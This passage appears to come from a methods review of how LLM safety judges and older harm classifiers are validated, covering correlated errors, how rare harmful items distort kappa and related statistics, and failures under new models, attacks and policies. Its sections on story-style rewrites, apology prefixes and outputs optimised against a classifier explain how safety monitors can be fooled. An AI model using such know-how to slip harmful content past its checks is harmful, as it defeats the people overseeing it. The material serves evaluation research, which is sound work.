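*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how hard each sentence pair was by how much the 100 people disagreed about it. It then simulated judges that did worse on harder pairs but were otherwise independent. When pairs were sorted into three levels, difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of independent judges. With ten levels, it accounted for 13% to 34% on the three sets of sentences tested. In another test, shuffling each model's errors among pairs of similar difficulty produced a mean phi of 0.06, far below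 the observed 0.391. Goel and colleagues also found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

However, disagreement among people shows how hard an item is for people. An item that is obvious to people but hard for every model would count as easy in this analysis, which would leave the shared errors it causes unexplained. Such items matter most when a judge is meant to replace human labellers. The 58 hateful images that Q16 and GPT-4V both classified as safe may include some of them, since people had recognized those images as hateful.

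### A classifier tested against language-model judges

Most of these studies compare general models with each other. The closest test of a classifier against judges is *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which studied two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Like a classifier, a decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, but its user can supply any question. Jev, the Decider and three language-model judges applied the same written criteria to the same material, including essays, conversations and chatbot replies that people had already rated.

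The pair then selected the mistakes that Jev had made most confidently, 12 from each of seven sets of ratings. Three judges rated these 84 items, giving 252 verdicts. In 242 verdicts (96.0%), the judge gave the same wrong rating as Jev. If the judges' mistakes were independent of Jev's, the expected share would be 50.3%. This baseline is high because it allows for habits such as strict marking, using how often each judge gave the same wrong rating to other items with the same criterion and correct rating. The judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's mistakes, compared with an expected 47.9%.

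The 96% applies only to Jev's most confident mistakes. The judges repeated Jev's mistakes as a whole in those seven sets 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected. People had also disagreed about many of the confident mistakes. In the six sets with ratings from several people, the raters were split on 62 of the 72 items selected. In some of these cases, Jev and the judges may have given a reasonable answer that narrowly lost the human vote.

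Shared training labels could explain part of the overlap. The Decider's makers used GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of its training data, and one of the three judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, is from the same series. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data. On a set of essays by language learners, however, the judges repeated the Decider's confident mistakes no more often than expected.

### How far the results apply to safety

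Most of the measurements of shared errors come from studies that did not set out to test judgments of harm. Kim and colleagues used exam questions and ratings of job applicants' résumés, Goel and colleagues used exam questions, and Gorbett and colleagues used factual statements. The other studies covered sentence pairs, written criteria and cultural values. The causes of shared errors also apply to safety judges, but the amount of shared error may differ.

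When two instruments can answer only "harmful" or "harmless" and both are wrong, they necessarily give the same wrong answer, so the equivalent of Kim and colleagues' 60% would always be 100%. For a safety judge, the important figure is how often both are wrong about the same item. Rao and Callison-Burch's results on yes-or-no checks of chatbots' health advice are probably a better guide to this than their 96%. In those checks, the judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident mistakes, against an expected 24.8%.

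The age of the classifier also matters. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This suggests that two current judges will share more mistakes than a current judge and a small, narrow tool such as NudeNet. The results therefore apply more readily to checks against a second judge or a classifier built from a language model than to checks against NudeNet or Q16. None of these studies measured phi between a judge's errors and those of either tool.

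The way shared errors distort scores should carry over to safety judges more reliably than the size of the distortion. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for others, less accurate models scored too high, especially those from the same developer, and more accurate models scored too low. In an example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller Qwen model answered 41% correctly and the Llama model 51%. In a validation study, the older classifier provides the answer key, so it can distort a judge's score in the same way.

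Safety tests provide some direct evidence of shared errors. The lenient judges in *aipsy-judge* missed the same failures, and an audit of jailbreak judges by Schwinn and colleagues found unanimous verdicts that were wrong.

### When the errors differ

A judge and a classifier can also err in opposite directions. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier mostly raised false alarms, while the larger Qwen model mostly missed harm. Both could be wrong on at most 10 of the 596 answers, because the classifier missed only 7 harmful answers and Qwen flagged only 3 harmless ones. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 22 answers, so the correlation between their errors (phi) was at most about −0.14.

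At most 3% of the labels that the judge and the classifier agreed on were wrong, while the classifier alone was wrong on 10% of the answers. The labels they agreed on were more reliable because the two had different weaknesses. They agreed on only 52% to 56% of the answers, which most researchers would regard as a failed validation.

Even when phi is negative, one instrument may not catch what the other misses. Qwen missed 223 of the 270 harmful answers, so it probably missed most of the 7 that the classifier missed. Anyone mainly worried about missed harm should calculate phi separately for harmful and harmless items.

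*WAtcher*'s own purpose-built detector caught 22 of the 26 hazards that at least eight of the paper's ten general judges missed. It also cleared all nine safe questions that at least eight judges flagged. Validating the detector by its agreement with the judges would have counted these correct verdicts against it. But the detector missed only five hazards in the whole test, and four of those were hazards that at least eight judges also missed.

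## How rare harmful items distort agreement figures

A well-defended system may produce only a few harmful outputs per thousand. A judge and an older classifier will then agree on most outputs because both leave the harmless ones unflagged, regardless of how they classify the harmful ones. Rarity also distorts most alternatives to raw agreement, some upwards and some downwards.

### High agreement without a single shared flag

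Suppose a judge and a classifier each flag 10 of 1,000 images but never flag the same one. They disagree on 20 images and agree on the other 980, which neither flagged, so raw agreement is 98%. With these flag rates, chance alone would produce 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.02% agreement, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = −0.01.

A very similar result appears in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a published safety benchmark for AI agents that write and edit software. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read the agents' logs for violations such as unnecessary changes to the computer's setup or wasted computing resources. Three people also labelled 200 runs. The judge matched their majority label on 92.5% of runs for unnecessary changes and 93.5% for wasted resources. The team considered this strong agreement, but kappa was −0.01 and −0.02 respectively.

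The judge and the people disagreed about unnecessary changes on 15 runs. If violations were the rarer label, a kappa of −0.01 means that one side flagged 14 runs, the other flagged one, and they flagged none in common. The judge probably flagged the 14, since its rate for this violation averages about 8% across the benchmark's main results. Whichever side flagged 14, a judge that never flagged anything would have matched the people on at least 93% of runs, slightly more than Gemini did. The team reported unnecessary changes in up to 53% of runs for one agent, but its human check contains no violation that both the judge and the people recognized.

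High agreement can also hide a judge with a very different standard. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess a chatbot's answers to requests for decisions or advice in areas such as finance. On whether the English answers were safe, the judges' labels matched 73.8% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was −0.04. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the answers unsafe. If five judges called every answer safe and a sixth called 80% of them unsafe, pairs of judges would still agree 73% of the time on average.

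### Kappa can fall while the instruments stay the same

A low kappa doesn't always mean that an instrument is poor. Suppose again that a judge and a classifier each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and make unrelated mistakes. Raw agreement is 82% at any prevalence, because both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%. But kappa falls from 0.64 when half the items are harmful to 0.12 when 2% are.

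With p for prevalence and f for the share of items that each instrument flags, kappa in this example is

kappa = J² × p(1 − p) / [f(1 − f)],

where J is each instrument's Youden's J, here 0.8. As prevalence falls from 50% to 2%, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to about 0.02. The denominator falls only to about 0.10, because false alarms keep both instruments flagging more than a tenth of the items. Out of 1,000 items, each instrument flags 116, but they have only 26 flags in common, and about 10 of those are shared false alarms. The low kappa accurately describes how little their flags overlap in this sample. It would be wrong to conclude that either instrument has become worse at recognizing harm.

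Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high agreement and low kappa in 1990 as the first of two paradoxes. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two vets decided whether dogs' eyes were healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, or 88%, but only one of those agreements was a rejection, and kappa was 0.18. When the team altered the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between acceptances and rejections, kappa rose to 0.77.

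Kappa can still be high when the items are imbalanced. The vets also accepted about nine in ten of the right eyes, but they disagreed on only one of 58, and kappa was 0.91. Imbalance makes kappa depend on a handful of items, and the 95% confidence interval for the left eyes was wide, from −0.02 to 0.38.

The second paradox is that kappa can be higher when two raters use the labels at different rates. In *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) compare pairs of raters who agree on 60% of items. If both say yes to 60% of them, kappa is 0.17. If one says yes to 60% and the other to 30%, chance agreement is lower and kappa rises to 0.26. A judge that flags twice as many items as the classifier could therefore get a higher kappa than one that flags the same number, even if both disagree with the classifier equally often. Researchers who compare judges by kappa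 should also report the flag rates.

### What the alternatives fix and what they hide

The table shows several statistics for the two examples. The first column of figures is for the instruments that never flag the same image, and the other columns are for the pair with 90% sensitivity and specificity.

| Statistic | No shared flags | 50% harmful | 10% harmful | 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
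| Raw agreement | 98% | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Youden's J, with the classifier as the truth | −0.01 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Agreement on flagged items | 0% | 82% | 50% | 22% |
| Agreement on unflagged items | 99% | 82% | 89% | 90% |

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2m(1 − m), where m is the average of the two flag rates. This value never exceeds 0.5 and approaches zero when flags are rare, so AC1 stays close to raw agreement. AC1 therefore doesn't drop sharply as kappa does, but it is also 0.98 for two instruments that have no flags in common. Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), another alternative, is twice the raw agreement minus one, which would be 0.96 for the same pair.

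Some recent papers rely on these coefficients and omit or discount kappa, which can be a useful warning. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa from its validation of a judge because the labels are skewed, and relies on raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. All three can be high without any agreement on the rare label. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, kappa was 0.000 on sets where one annotator had given every item the same label. The team attributed this to skew and took the high AC1 values as evidence of strong reliability. But an annotator who always gives the same answer hasn't shown any ability to recognize the exceptions, and the zero kappa reflects that.

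AC1 also needs its own scale. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* gives an example in which the same psychiatric ratings have a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. A common scale for kappa would label the first "moderate" and the second "substantial", but *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using that scale for AC1. Vach and Gerke, as summarized in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), argue that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model instead of repairing the same measure. Reporting raw agreement, kappa and AC1 together, as *Whose Safety?* (2026) does, at least lets readers see when they differ.

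Cicchetti and Feinstein's solution was to report agreement separately for each label. For flagged items, this is twice the number that both instruments flag, divided by their total number of flags. This figure is zero for the pair with no shared flags, so the problem is immediately visible. Separate figures also explain the vets' low kappa, since their agreement was 94% on acceptances and 22% on rejections. These percentages are easy to understand, but they include agreement by chance and change with prevalence.

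The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the two sets of labels, equals kappa when both instruments flag the same number of items. Foody examines its advocates' claim that it is high only when a classifier does well on both harmful and harmless items. That makes it a good safeguard against a judge that flags almost nothing. But the MCC depends on prevalence even when the reference labels are all correct. For an instrument with 90% sensitivity and specificity, it falls from 0.80 when half the items are harmful to 0.35 when 2% are.

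The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison between evaluators. In *MAVEN*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models rate news and social media items from −2 to 2 on six values, such as peace and justice. Qwen2.5-VL-3B matched the human-verified ratings 63.0% of the time and GPT-4o only 47.1%. But on weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones, GPT-4o scored 0.563 and the Qwen model 0.238. A likely reason is that most items have little to do with most of the values, so a model that usually answers zero is often right.

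### The case for Youden's J

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that teams should choose judges by Youden's J because benchmarks compare flag rates. If a share x of a system's outputs is harmful, a judge with sensitivity S and specificity T flags

flag rate = Sx + (1 − T)(1 − x).

If two systems' true rates differ by Δx and a judge has the same error rates on both, the false alarms cancel out and the flag rates differ by (S + T − 1)Δx, or JΔx, where S is the judge's sensitivity and T is its specificity. A judge with a J of 0.6 therefore shrinks a true gap of 10 percentage points to 6. Balanced accuracy, the average of S and T, equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J.

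Sensitivity and specificity are calculated separately for harmful and harmless items, so J doesn't depend on how many there are of each. Precision, F1 and accuracy do, so the mix of items can change which judge a team picks. Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled answers, 83 of them violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 76% | 57% |
| Specificity | 85% | 92% |
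| Precision | 32% | 41% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B scores higher on accuracy and F1, but Judge A scores higher on J. The team also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. In 75.2% of them, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked systems best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated judges ranged from perfect to worse than useless, so the advantage may be smaller among judges that people would seriously consider using.

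J also leaves out random variation, which matters when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of one system's outputs are harmful and 2% of another's, and each judge scores 5,000 outputs per system. Judge A's flag rates for the two systems would differ by 0.61 percentage points on average, with a standard error of 0.72 because its many false alarms add noise. Judge B's would differ by 0.49 points, with a standard error of 0.55. Judge B would therefore rank the two systems correctly slightly more often, despite its lower J.

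The more serious objection for a judge checked against Q16 or NudeNet is that J is independent of prevalence only if the reference is perfect. Foody showed this for J, sensitivity and specificity alike. In the earlier example, the judge's true J is always 0.80, but with the classifier's labels as the truth, it appears to be 0.64 at 50% prevalence and 0.12 at 2%. If the mistakes are unrelated,

apparent J = judge's J × classifier's J × p(1 − p) / [r(1 − r)],

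where r is the classifier's flag rate. Everything after the judge's J is the same for all judges tested on the same items. Comparing judges by apparent J can therefore still identify the best one, even though the values are too low and can't be compared with those from another dataset. Shared mistakes remove even this advantage, because they inflate apparent J for some judges more than others.

A judge's true J also affects how well researchers can correct a flag rate for known errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives the corrected rate as (flag rate + specificity − 1) / J. Because the formula divides by J, the variance grows with 1/J², so halving J quadruples it. J can also differ between the systems being compared. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, Fiedler estimated its J at 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's.

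### Precision on a balanced test set

Precision depends on prevalence even when the labels are perfect:

precision = Sp / [Sp + (1 − T)(1 − p)].

For a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity, 90% of flags are correct when half the items are harmful. That share falls to 50% when 10% of items are harmful, to 16% when 2% are, and to 0.9% when one in a thousand is. The judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless items in every case, but the rarer harmful items are, the more harmless items there are for each harmful one. For 90% of flags to be correct when 2% of items are harmful, a judge with the same sensitivity would need a specificity of 99.8%.

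Test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. This measures sensitivity and specificity efficiently, but the resulting precision won't hold in ordinary use. *Poly-Guard* (2025) is a balanced test for models that screen text for policy violations. On social media content, the models' average precision was 70.1% and their average sensitivity was 47.9%. The paper interprets the gap as a tendency to avoid false alarms. But these averages imply that the models flagged roughly 20% of the harmless items. If 2% of real posts broke the rules, only about 5% of such a model's flags would be correct.

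The same problem limits Gao's suggestion of multiplying an attack success rate by the classifier's precision. That worked for the HarmBench classifier when 45% of the answers were harmful. If only 2% were harmful and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, it would flag 17.6% of answers. Multiplying by the published precision of 83.5% would give an estimate of 14.7%, about seven times the true rate, because the classifier's precision on these answers would be only 11%. The correction that uses sensitivity and specificity would give the right rate, provided that neither had changed.

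### How many harmful items a check needs

Only harmful items provide information about sensitivity, so the number of harmful items in a sample matters much more than its total size. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus m around a sensitivity S, the approximate number of harmful items needed is

n = 1.96² × S(1 − S) / m².

The table assumes that the true sensitivity is about 80% and that researchers label a simple random sample.

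| Margin of error | Harmful items needed | Items to label at 10% prevalence | At 2% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 620 | 3,100 | 62,000 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 2,460 | 12,300 | 246,000 |

These totals give the required number of harmful items only on average, so a particular sample may contain fewer. If nothing is known about the sensitivity, the safe assumption is 50%, which raises the required numbers of harmful items to 97 and 385.

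If 2% of outputs are harmful, a random sample of 200 would contain about four harmful ones. Even if the judge caught all four, its true sensitivity could be as low as 40%, the lower end of an exact 95% interval. To be 95% confident that a judge catches at least 95% of harmful items, researchers would need to test it on 59 of them with no misses.

Choosing between judges can take fewer labels than measuring how much harm one of them misses. In simulations by Collot and colleagues, labelling more than about 1,000 to 2,000 items did little to improve the choice of judge. But in their example with 1,000 answers and 83 violations, Judge A's sensitivity still has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. In Do and colleagues' 200 runs, people found at most 14 unnecessary changes, and probably only one.

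## Whether agreement carries over to new models, styles and topics

Even if researchers check a judge on many harmful items, they learn only how it performs on those kinds of items. They then use it on models that did not exist when they checked it. Distribution shift is any difference between the items on which a judge was checked and those on which it is used. The shift can come from the model being judged, the style of its answers, the topic, the definition of harm, or a defence or attack that someone has optimised against the classifier.

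### Why an agreement figure moves

Raw agreement is an average over different kinds of items. If kind k makes up a share wₖ of the sample and the two instruments agree on a share Aₖ of it, then

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

Suppose a judge and a classifier agree on 97% of plain answers and 60% of answers written as stories. In a check where 5% of answers are stories, they agree on about 95% overall. If a new model writes half its answers as stories, agreement drops to 78.5%, although neither the judge nor the classifier has changed.

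Researchers who know the agreement for each style can predict this drop by changing the weight given to each style. But that doesn't help if the new model writes stories that are harder to judge than the old ones or answers in a style the check never included.

Agreement can also hold steady while accuracy falls sharply. If the judge and the older classifier never flag stories, they agree on every story, so a model that tells more stories will raise their agreement rate, however harmful the stories are.

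### New models and new attacks

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested how well safety judges perform on answers from different models and attacks. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and sent them to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 27B and Qwen3 32B), both directly and through four automated attacks. StrongREJECT, a fine-tuned scoring model, then rated every answer from 0 to 1, and people labelled only those above 0.5.

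The labellers rated each answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. Because they rated compliance, instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful. The team labelled 2,370 answers and paid outside labellers for another 4,272, or 6,642 in total. The team reviewed 90 labelling assignments and found 95% agreement on whether an answer was harmful.

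Of the 6,642 answers in this sample that StrongREJECT flagged, people considered 1,437 (22%) harmful, so more than three quarters of the flags were false alarms. The paper gives 78% as the harmful share, but that can't be right, because it also reports that the number of answers fell with each step up the scale.

The team compared the human labels with those of Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. All four are trained for safety work rather than general models given a prompt, so the results apply most directly to the tools that researchers might use as a reference. For the main comparison, the team selected 2,746 answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pair of model and attack. The judges' average accuracy was in the mid-50s, compared with 50% for guessing.

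Accuracy also varied with the model and the attack. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for Gemma 27B. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team picked the example from many comparisons and 13 points is only about twice the standard error, given an average of about 137 answers per pair of model and attack. The low overall accuracy is much better established than any particular difference between models.

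A different threshold would not have helped much. When JailJudge scored Llama's answers, a randomly chosen harmful answer had a 48% to 64% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, depending on the attack, while random scores would give 50%.

### Unanimous and wrong

Schwinn and colleagues also tested whether agreement among the four judges was a sign that they were right. Their concordance score is one minus the entropy of the votes, which is 1 if all four judges agree, 0.19 if they split three to one and 0 if they split evenly. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1 but the judges' labels mostly contradicted the human ones.

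In another test, the team set aside one judge at a time and looked at the answers that the other three had all labelled wrongly. Three of the four judges, with overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%, were right on only 23%, 17% and 30% of these answers, respectively. When exactly one of the other three had been right, the judge set aside was right on 34% to 45% of answers.

A shared tendency to flag too much could produce much of this pattern. Suppose four judges each catch 90% of harmful answers but clear only 20% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. Each is right on 55% of a balanced sample. Almost every answer that three of them get wrong is harmless, so the fourth is right on only about 20% of those answers. The test therefore doesn't show whether the judges share more mistakes than this tendency would produce, and finding out would require the measures of shared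 errors described earlier. Even if they don't, a second judge of this sort would confirm most of the first one's false alarms.

The team suggests restricting benchmarks to requests that are easier to judge. Keeping the best 41 of the 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%. But the team chose those 41 by the judges' accuracy on the same labelled answers, so some of the improvement is probably luck. A benchmark without the harder requests would also measure less of what matters.

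### What the near-chance figures describe

The main limitation of this study is that people labelled only answers StrongREJECT had already flagged, so the accuracies don't cover all the answers the models gave. Most attacks end in a plain refusal, which any of these judges would probably label correctly.

Suppose a judge labels 1,000 answers. StrongREJECT flags 180 of them, and half of those are harmful. If the judge is right on 100 of the flagged answers and 805 of the rest, its accuracy is 56% on the flagged answers and 90.5% overall. A sample of only the flagged answers includes StrongREJECT's false alarms but none of the harmless answers it cleared, so a judge with similar weaknesses will look especially bad. The sample also omits the harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, so we can't use it to calculate how much harm a judge would miss overall.

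The headline comparison with a coin flip is therefore too broad to describe safety judges in general. It is still alarming for research on attacks, because researchers count flagged answers as successful attacks. A judge that correctly clears refusals but can't separate harmful flagged answers from harmless ones will give poor estimates of how often attacks work.

### The style of the answer

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of style by changing it while keeping the content as close as possible to the original. They took 100 labelled answers, half of them harmful, from JailbreakBench, another collection of jailbreak results, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. People who weren't shown the originals then labelled the rewritten answers, and their labels matched the old ones for 99% to 100% of the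 rewrites.

The table shows how turning the answers into stories affected four dedicated safety classifiers. Each group contains 50 answers.

| Classifier | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, stories | Harmless answers flagged, original | Harmless answers flagged, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 | 5 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
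| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 9 |

The HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose by 24 percentage points, the largest increase from any of the three rewrites. Its accuracy fell by only 8 points, from 83% to 75%, because it also raised fewer false alarms. Llama Guard 3 instead flagged slightly more answers. Bulleted lists made little difference to any of the four. Each group had 50 answers, so a change of one or two is not meaningful, but the HarmBench classifier's 12 extra misses are hard to dismiss.

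Such a shift can make one model look safer than another when both are equally safe. Suppose 20% of each model's answers are harmful, but one model writes plainly and the other tells stories. At these error rates, the HarmBench classifier would flag about 35% of the first model's answers and 24% of the second's.

The same classifier's accuracy now has several very different values:

| Answers | HarmBench classifier's accuracy |
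|---|---|
| Its makers' validation answers, tested by Gao | 90% |
| JailbreakBench answers | 83% |
| The same answers rewritten as stories | 75% |
| Flagged answers to direct requests, Gemma 27B | 58% |
| Flagged answers to direct requests, Llama 3.1 8B | 45% |

The last two figures are low partly because of how Schwinn and colleagues selected the answers, but even the first three differ by up to 15 points.

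An apology can influence a judge even when the rest of the answer is unchanged. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 language models which of two answers was safer, or whether they were equally safe. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began by apologizing and saying the chatbot could not respond. The harmful content still followed, so the right verdict was a tie. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the apologetic version, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

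| Judge | Net preference for the apology |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 83% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46% |
| Command R Plus | −2% |
| Command R | −49% |

The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by 15 percentage points when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and by 13 when GPT-4o was. Those shifts are still larger than many of the differences that safety papers report. The order of the answers had an even larger effect on some judges, up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

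Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain why an ordinary validation study can miss a judge's sensitivity to wording such as apologies. If 80% of the safe answers in the labelled sample contain an apology, a judge can agree with people by recognising apologies. Its agreement will then fall on a sample without that pattern. In their tests, the larger models agreed more with people but were not consistently less sensitive to such wording. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and their task was unusual because they had to choose the safer of two nearly identical answers. But Gao found a similar weakness in yes-or-no verdicts when a sentence of refusal preceded harmful answers.

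### When a style matches the definition

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how a judge's instructions can make it vulnerable to a particular style. Eight language models sorted 900 answers from each of two chatbots into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The instructions described an evasion as an answer that deflects into fiction, roleplay, an educational overview or disclaimers without giving harmful detail. Several of the attacks produced answers that looked like fiction or history but contained harmful detail.

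Small judges often labelled these answers as evasions. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of labels for Gemma 3 12B's answers, but it missed all 128 answers that Gemini labelled as compliance. Agreement would have been 71.6% if it had labelled every answer as a refusal.

The failure carried over to other chatbots and requests. Llama kept the compliance label for 8 of 152 such answers from Qwen2.5 7B, 1 of 101 from the same model on new requests, and 2 of 41 from Phi-4-mini. The larger judges and those that reasoned before answering did much better. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, kept the label for 93% to 99% of the answers in each of the four sets.

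All eight judges found more compliance in Qwen's answers than in Gemma's, but human labels don't confirm that ranking. People labelled a sample of answers from each chatbot, and the weighted compliance rates from their labels were 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma. The samples are too small to show which chatbot complied more often. They do suggest that Gemini missed a good deal of compliance, since its rates on the same items were 16.5% for Qwen and 14.9% for Gemma.

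### New topics and changed definitions

New vocabulary is a problem for any judge that learned from older text. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) collected 194 requests whose safety depended on slang or events from after July 2024, and used them to test 13 judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained for safety work. Explaining the unfamiliar term in the prompt raised the average F1 score by 0.06, with results ranging from a gain of 0.09 for one of OpenAI's open models to a slight loss for Qwen3. A team can try this with a prompted judge, but not with Q16 or Perspective, which offer no way to supply an explanation.

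The definition of harm can also change. A newspaper may permit accounts of violence that a general chatbot should avoid, and a country may prohibit content that is acceptable elsewhere. Alloula and colleagues used 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese to test whether judges follow such changes. One new policy allowed everything about self-harm and prohibited everything about sex. Another prohibited any mention of five sensitive topics, even neutral information.

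Under the new policies, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although more than 15% should have changed. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. Removing the original policy from the prompt had almost no effect, which suggests that the judges had been applying a similar standard learned in training. High agreement with people under an ordinary policy therefore doesn't show that a judge follows the policy in its prompt.

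The judges could understand the new rules. They made more than twice as many of the required changes when they sorted requests into categories 1 and 2 by the same criteria, with all reference to safety removed. Most also followed a deliberately absurd policy that prohibited only ball sports. But the Claude models and a small Cohere model wrongly flagged 15% to 45% of a set of genuinely unsafe items that this policy allowed.

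An older classifier can't follow a new policy. If the judge also keeps its old standard, the two will agree as much as before, so repeating the check won't show that the judge is out of date. A judge that does follow the new policy will start to disagree with the classifier, which could look like a loss of accuracy.

Judges do respond to some changes in policy. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) had five judges assess records of AI agents' actions under a strict policy and then under a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable judge in the study, changed 118 of 200 verdicts, all from unsafe to safe.

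The results probably differ because the policies required different kinds of change. A judge can become more lenient by moving its threshold along a severity scale it already has. Alloula and colleagues asked judges to allow or prohibit whole categories, contrary to what the judges had learned in training. It is also easier for a judge to shift its verdicts in the right direction than by the right amount. The same relaxation changed 64 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 141 of DeepSeek-V3.2's, and these can't both be the right number for the same records.

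Judges can also change their verdicts when a policy is reworded without changing its meaning. Weng and colleagues had three people confirm that rewritten policies were equivalent to the originals, then subtracted the changes that occurred when the same prompt was rerun. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy still changed 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts and 6.4% of Claude Haiku's. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no effect beyond its ordinary variation between runs. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, partly because 31% of the verdicts it changed under equivalent wording were on clear cases. That share includes changes that could have occurred with an identical prompt, so it is weak evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

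Even a judge's stability may not carry over from one policy to another. GPT-5.4 mini was the least affected of the four smaller judges under the team's main policy but the most affected under another. A team that rewrites its prompt after validating a judge therefore needs to check the judge again.

### Outputs optimised against the classifier

A defence that filters outputs with a classifier changes which outputs are left for that classifier to judge. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are harmful, and the classifier flags 80% of the harmful outputs and clears 95% of the harmless ones. The defence discards each flagged output and generates another until the classifier clears one. The classifier then flags none of the final outputs, but 2.3% of them are still harmful, because it clears 87.5% of the original outputs, and harmful outputs that it missed make up 2 of those 87.5 percentage points.

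The classifier's sensitivity on the final outputs is also zero, because it missed every harmful output that remains. A perfect judge would still agree with it on 97.7% of outputs, and a judge that flagged nothing would agree with it on all of them. We can't tell these two judges apart from agreement measured before the defence existed, or from a high agreement figure afterwards.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) give an early example in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained a language model on web text after removing documents that scored high on Perspective, a toxicity classifier. They also filtered the model's outputs with another toxicity classifier and steered it away from toxic text as it wrote. They then generated 25 continuations for each non-toxic prompt and measured the share of prompts with at least one continuation that Perspective scored above 0.5. The strongest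 combination of methods reduced this share from 44% to 1%.

At least three people then rated each of 300 texts per setting. Human ratings of toxicity fell roughly in line with Perspective's scores, so the methods had worked. But among the texts that still scored above 0.75, people rated far fewer as toxic than the scores implied. After the strongest interventions, most of these texts were false alarms. For the model trained on the most strictly filtered text, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

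So Perspective was still useful for ranking the methods overall, but its individual flags had become unreliable. Precision falls when toxic text becomes rarer, so part of the loss in precision would have occurred even if the kind of text hadn't changed. The study doesn't separate the effect of rarer toxic text from that of a change in the kind of text.

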